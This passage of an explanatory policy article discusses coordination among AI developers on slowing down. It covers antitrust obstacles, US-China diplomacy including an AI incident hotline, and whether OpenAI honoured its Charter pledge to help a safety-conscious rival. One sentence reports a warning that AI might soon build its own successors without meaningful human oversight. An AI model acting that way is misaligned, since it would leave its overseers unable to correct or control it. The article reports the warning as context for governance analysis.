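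Even a modest agreement to share information might have helped in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic did not disclose its own training pause until the end of August.

Competition law limits what companies can agree on. The Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay a model on its own, but a promise between rivals to delay together looks like an agreement to limit supply. Good intentions may not be enough to defend it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would make buildings unsafe. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

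Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, also mentioned antitrust problems. Companies face less antitrust risk when they agree on how to test models or jointly ask for a law. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law, but it would need to define them narrowly so that companies could not use a shared hold to keep prices high.

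Governments have made less progress. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline might keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not oblige either country to hold anything back. A treaty requiring them to do so would need inspections, and each side would want to stay able to restart if the other broke it, just as the United States wanted to stay able to resume nuclear tests after the test ban of 1963.

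### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, promises that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to individual agreements but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

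If OpenAI kept this promise, a rival's success would lead it to stop racing when the other arrangements are under most strain. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close enough and careful enough, and no outside body could overrule it. It has a commercial interest in deciding that the rival was not, and could question a competitor's values indefinitely.

The promise became more relevant in June 2026, when Anthropic warned, according to Axios, that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI continued to release competing models instead of stepping aside to help Anthropic. This does not prove that OpenAI broke the Charter, since Anthropic had not claimed a better-than-even chance of general intelligence within two years, and OpenAI may have considered itself just as close.

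The November essay does not mention the promise. It says that AI developers must keep competing while they agree on common standards, and that many companies should be able to succeed. In that future, OpenAI would keep developing its own models alongside a careful rival's instead of lending the rival its staff and computers. Competition law could be another obstacle. OpenAI could legally withdraw from the race by itself, but under the Charter, it is expected to work out the terms with the rival, and an agreement by one leading company to stop competing with another would probably need government approval.
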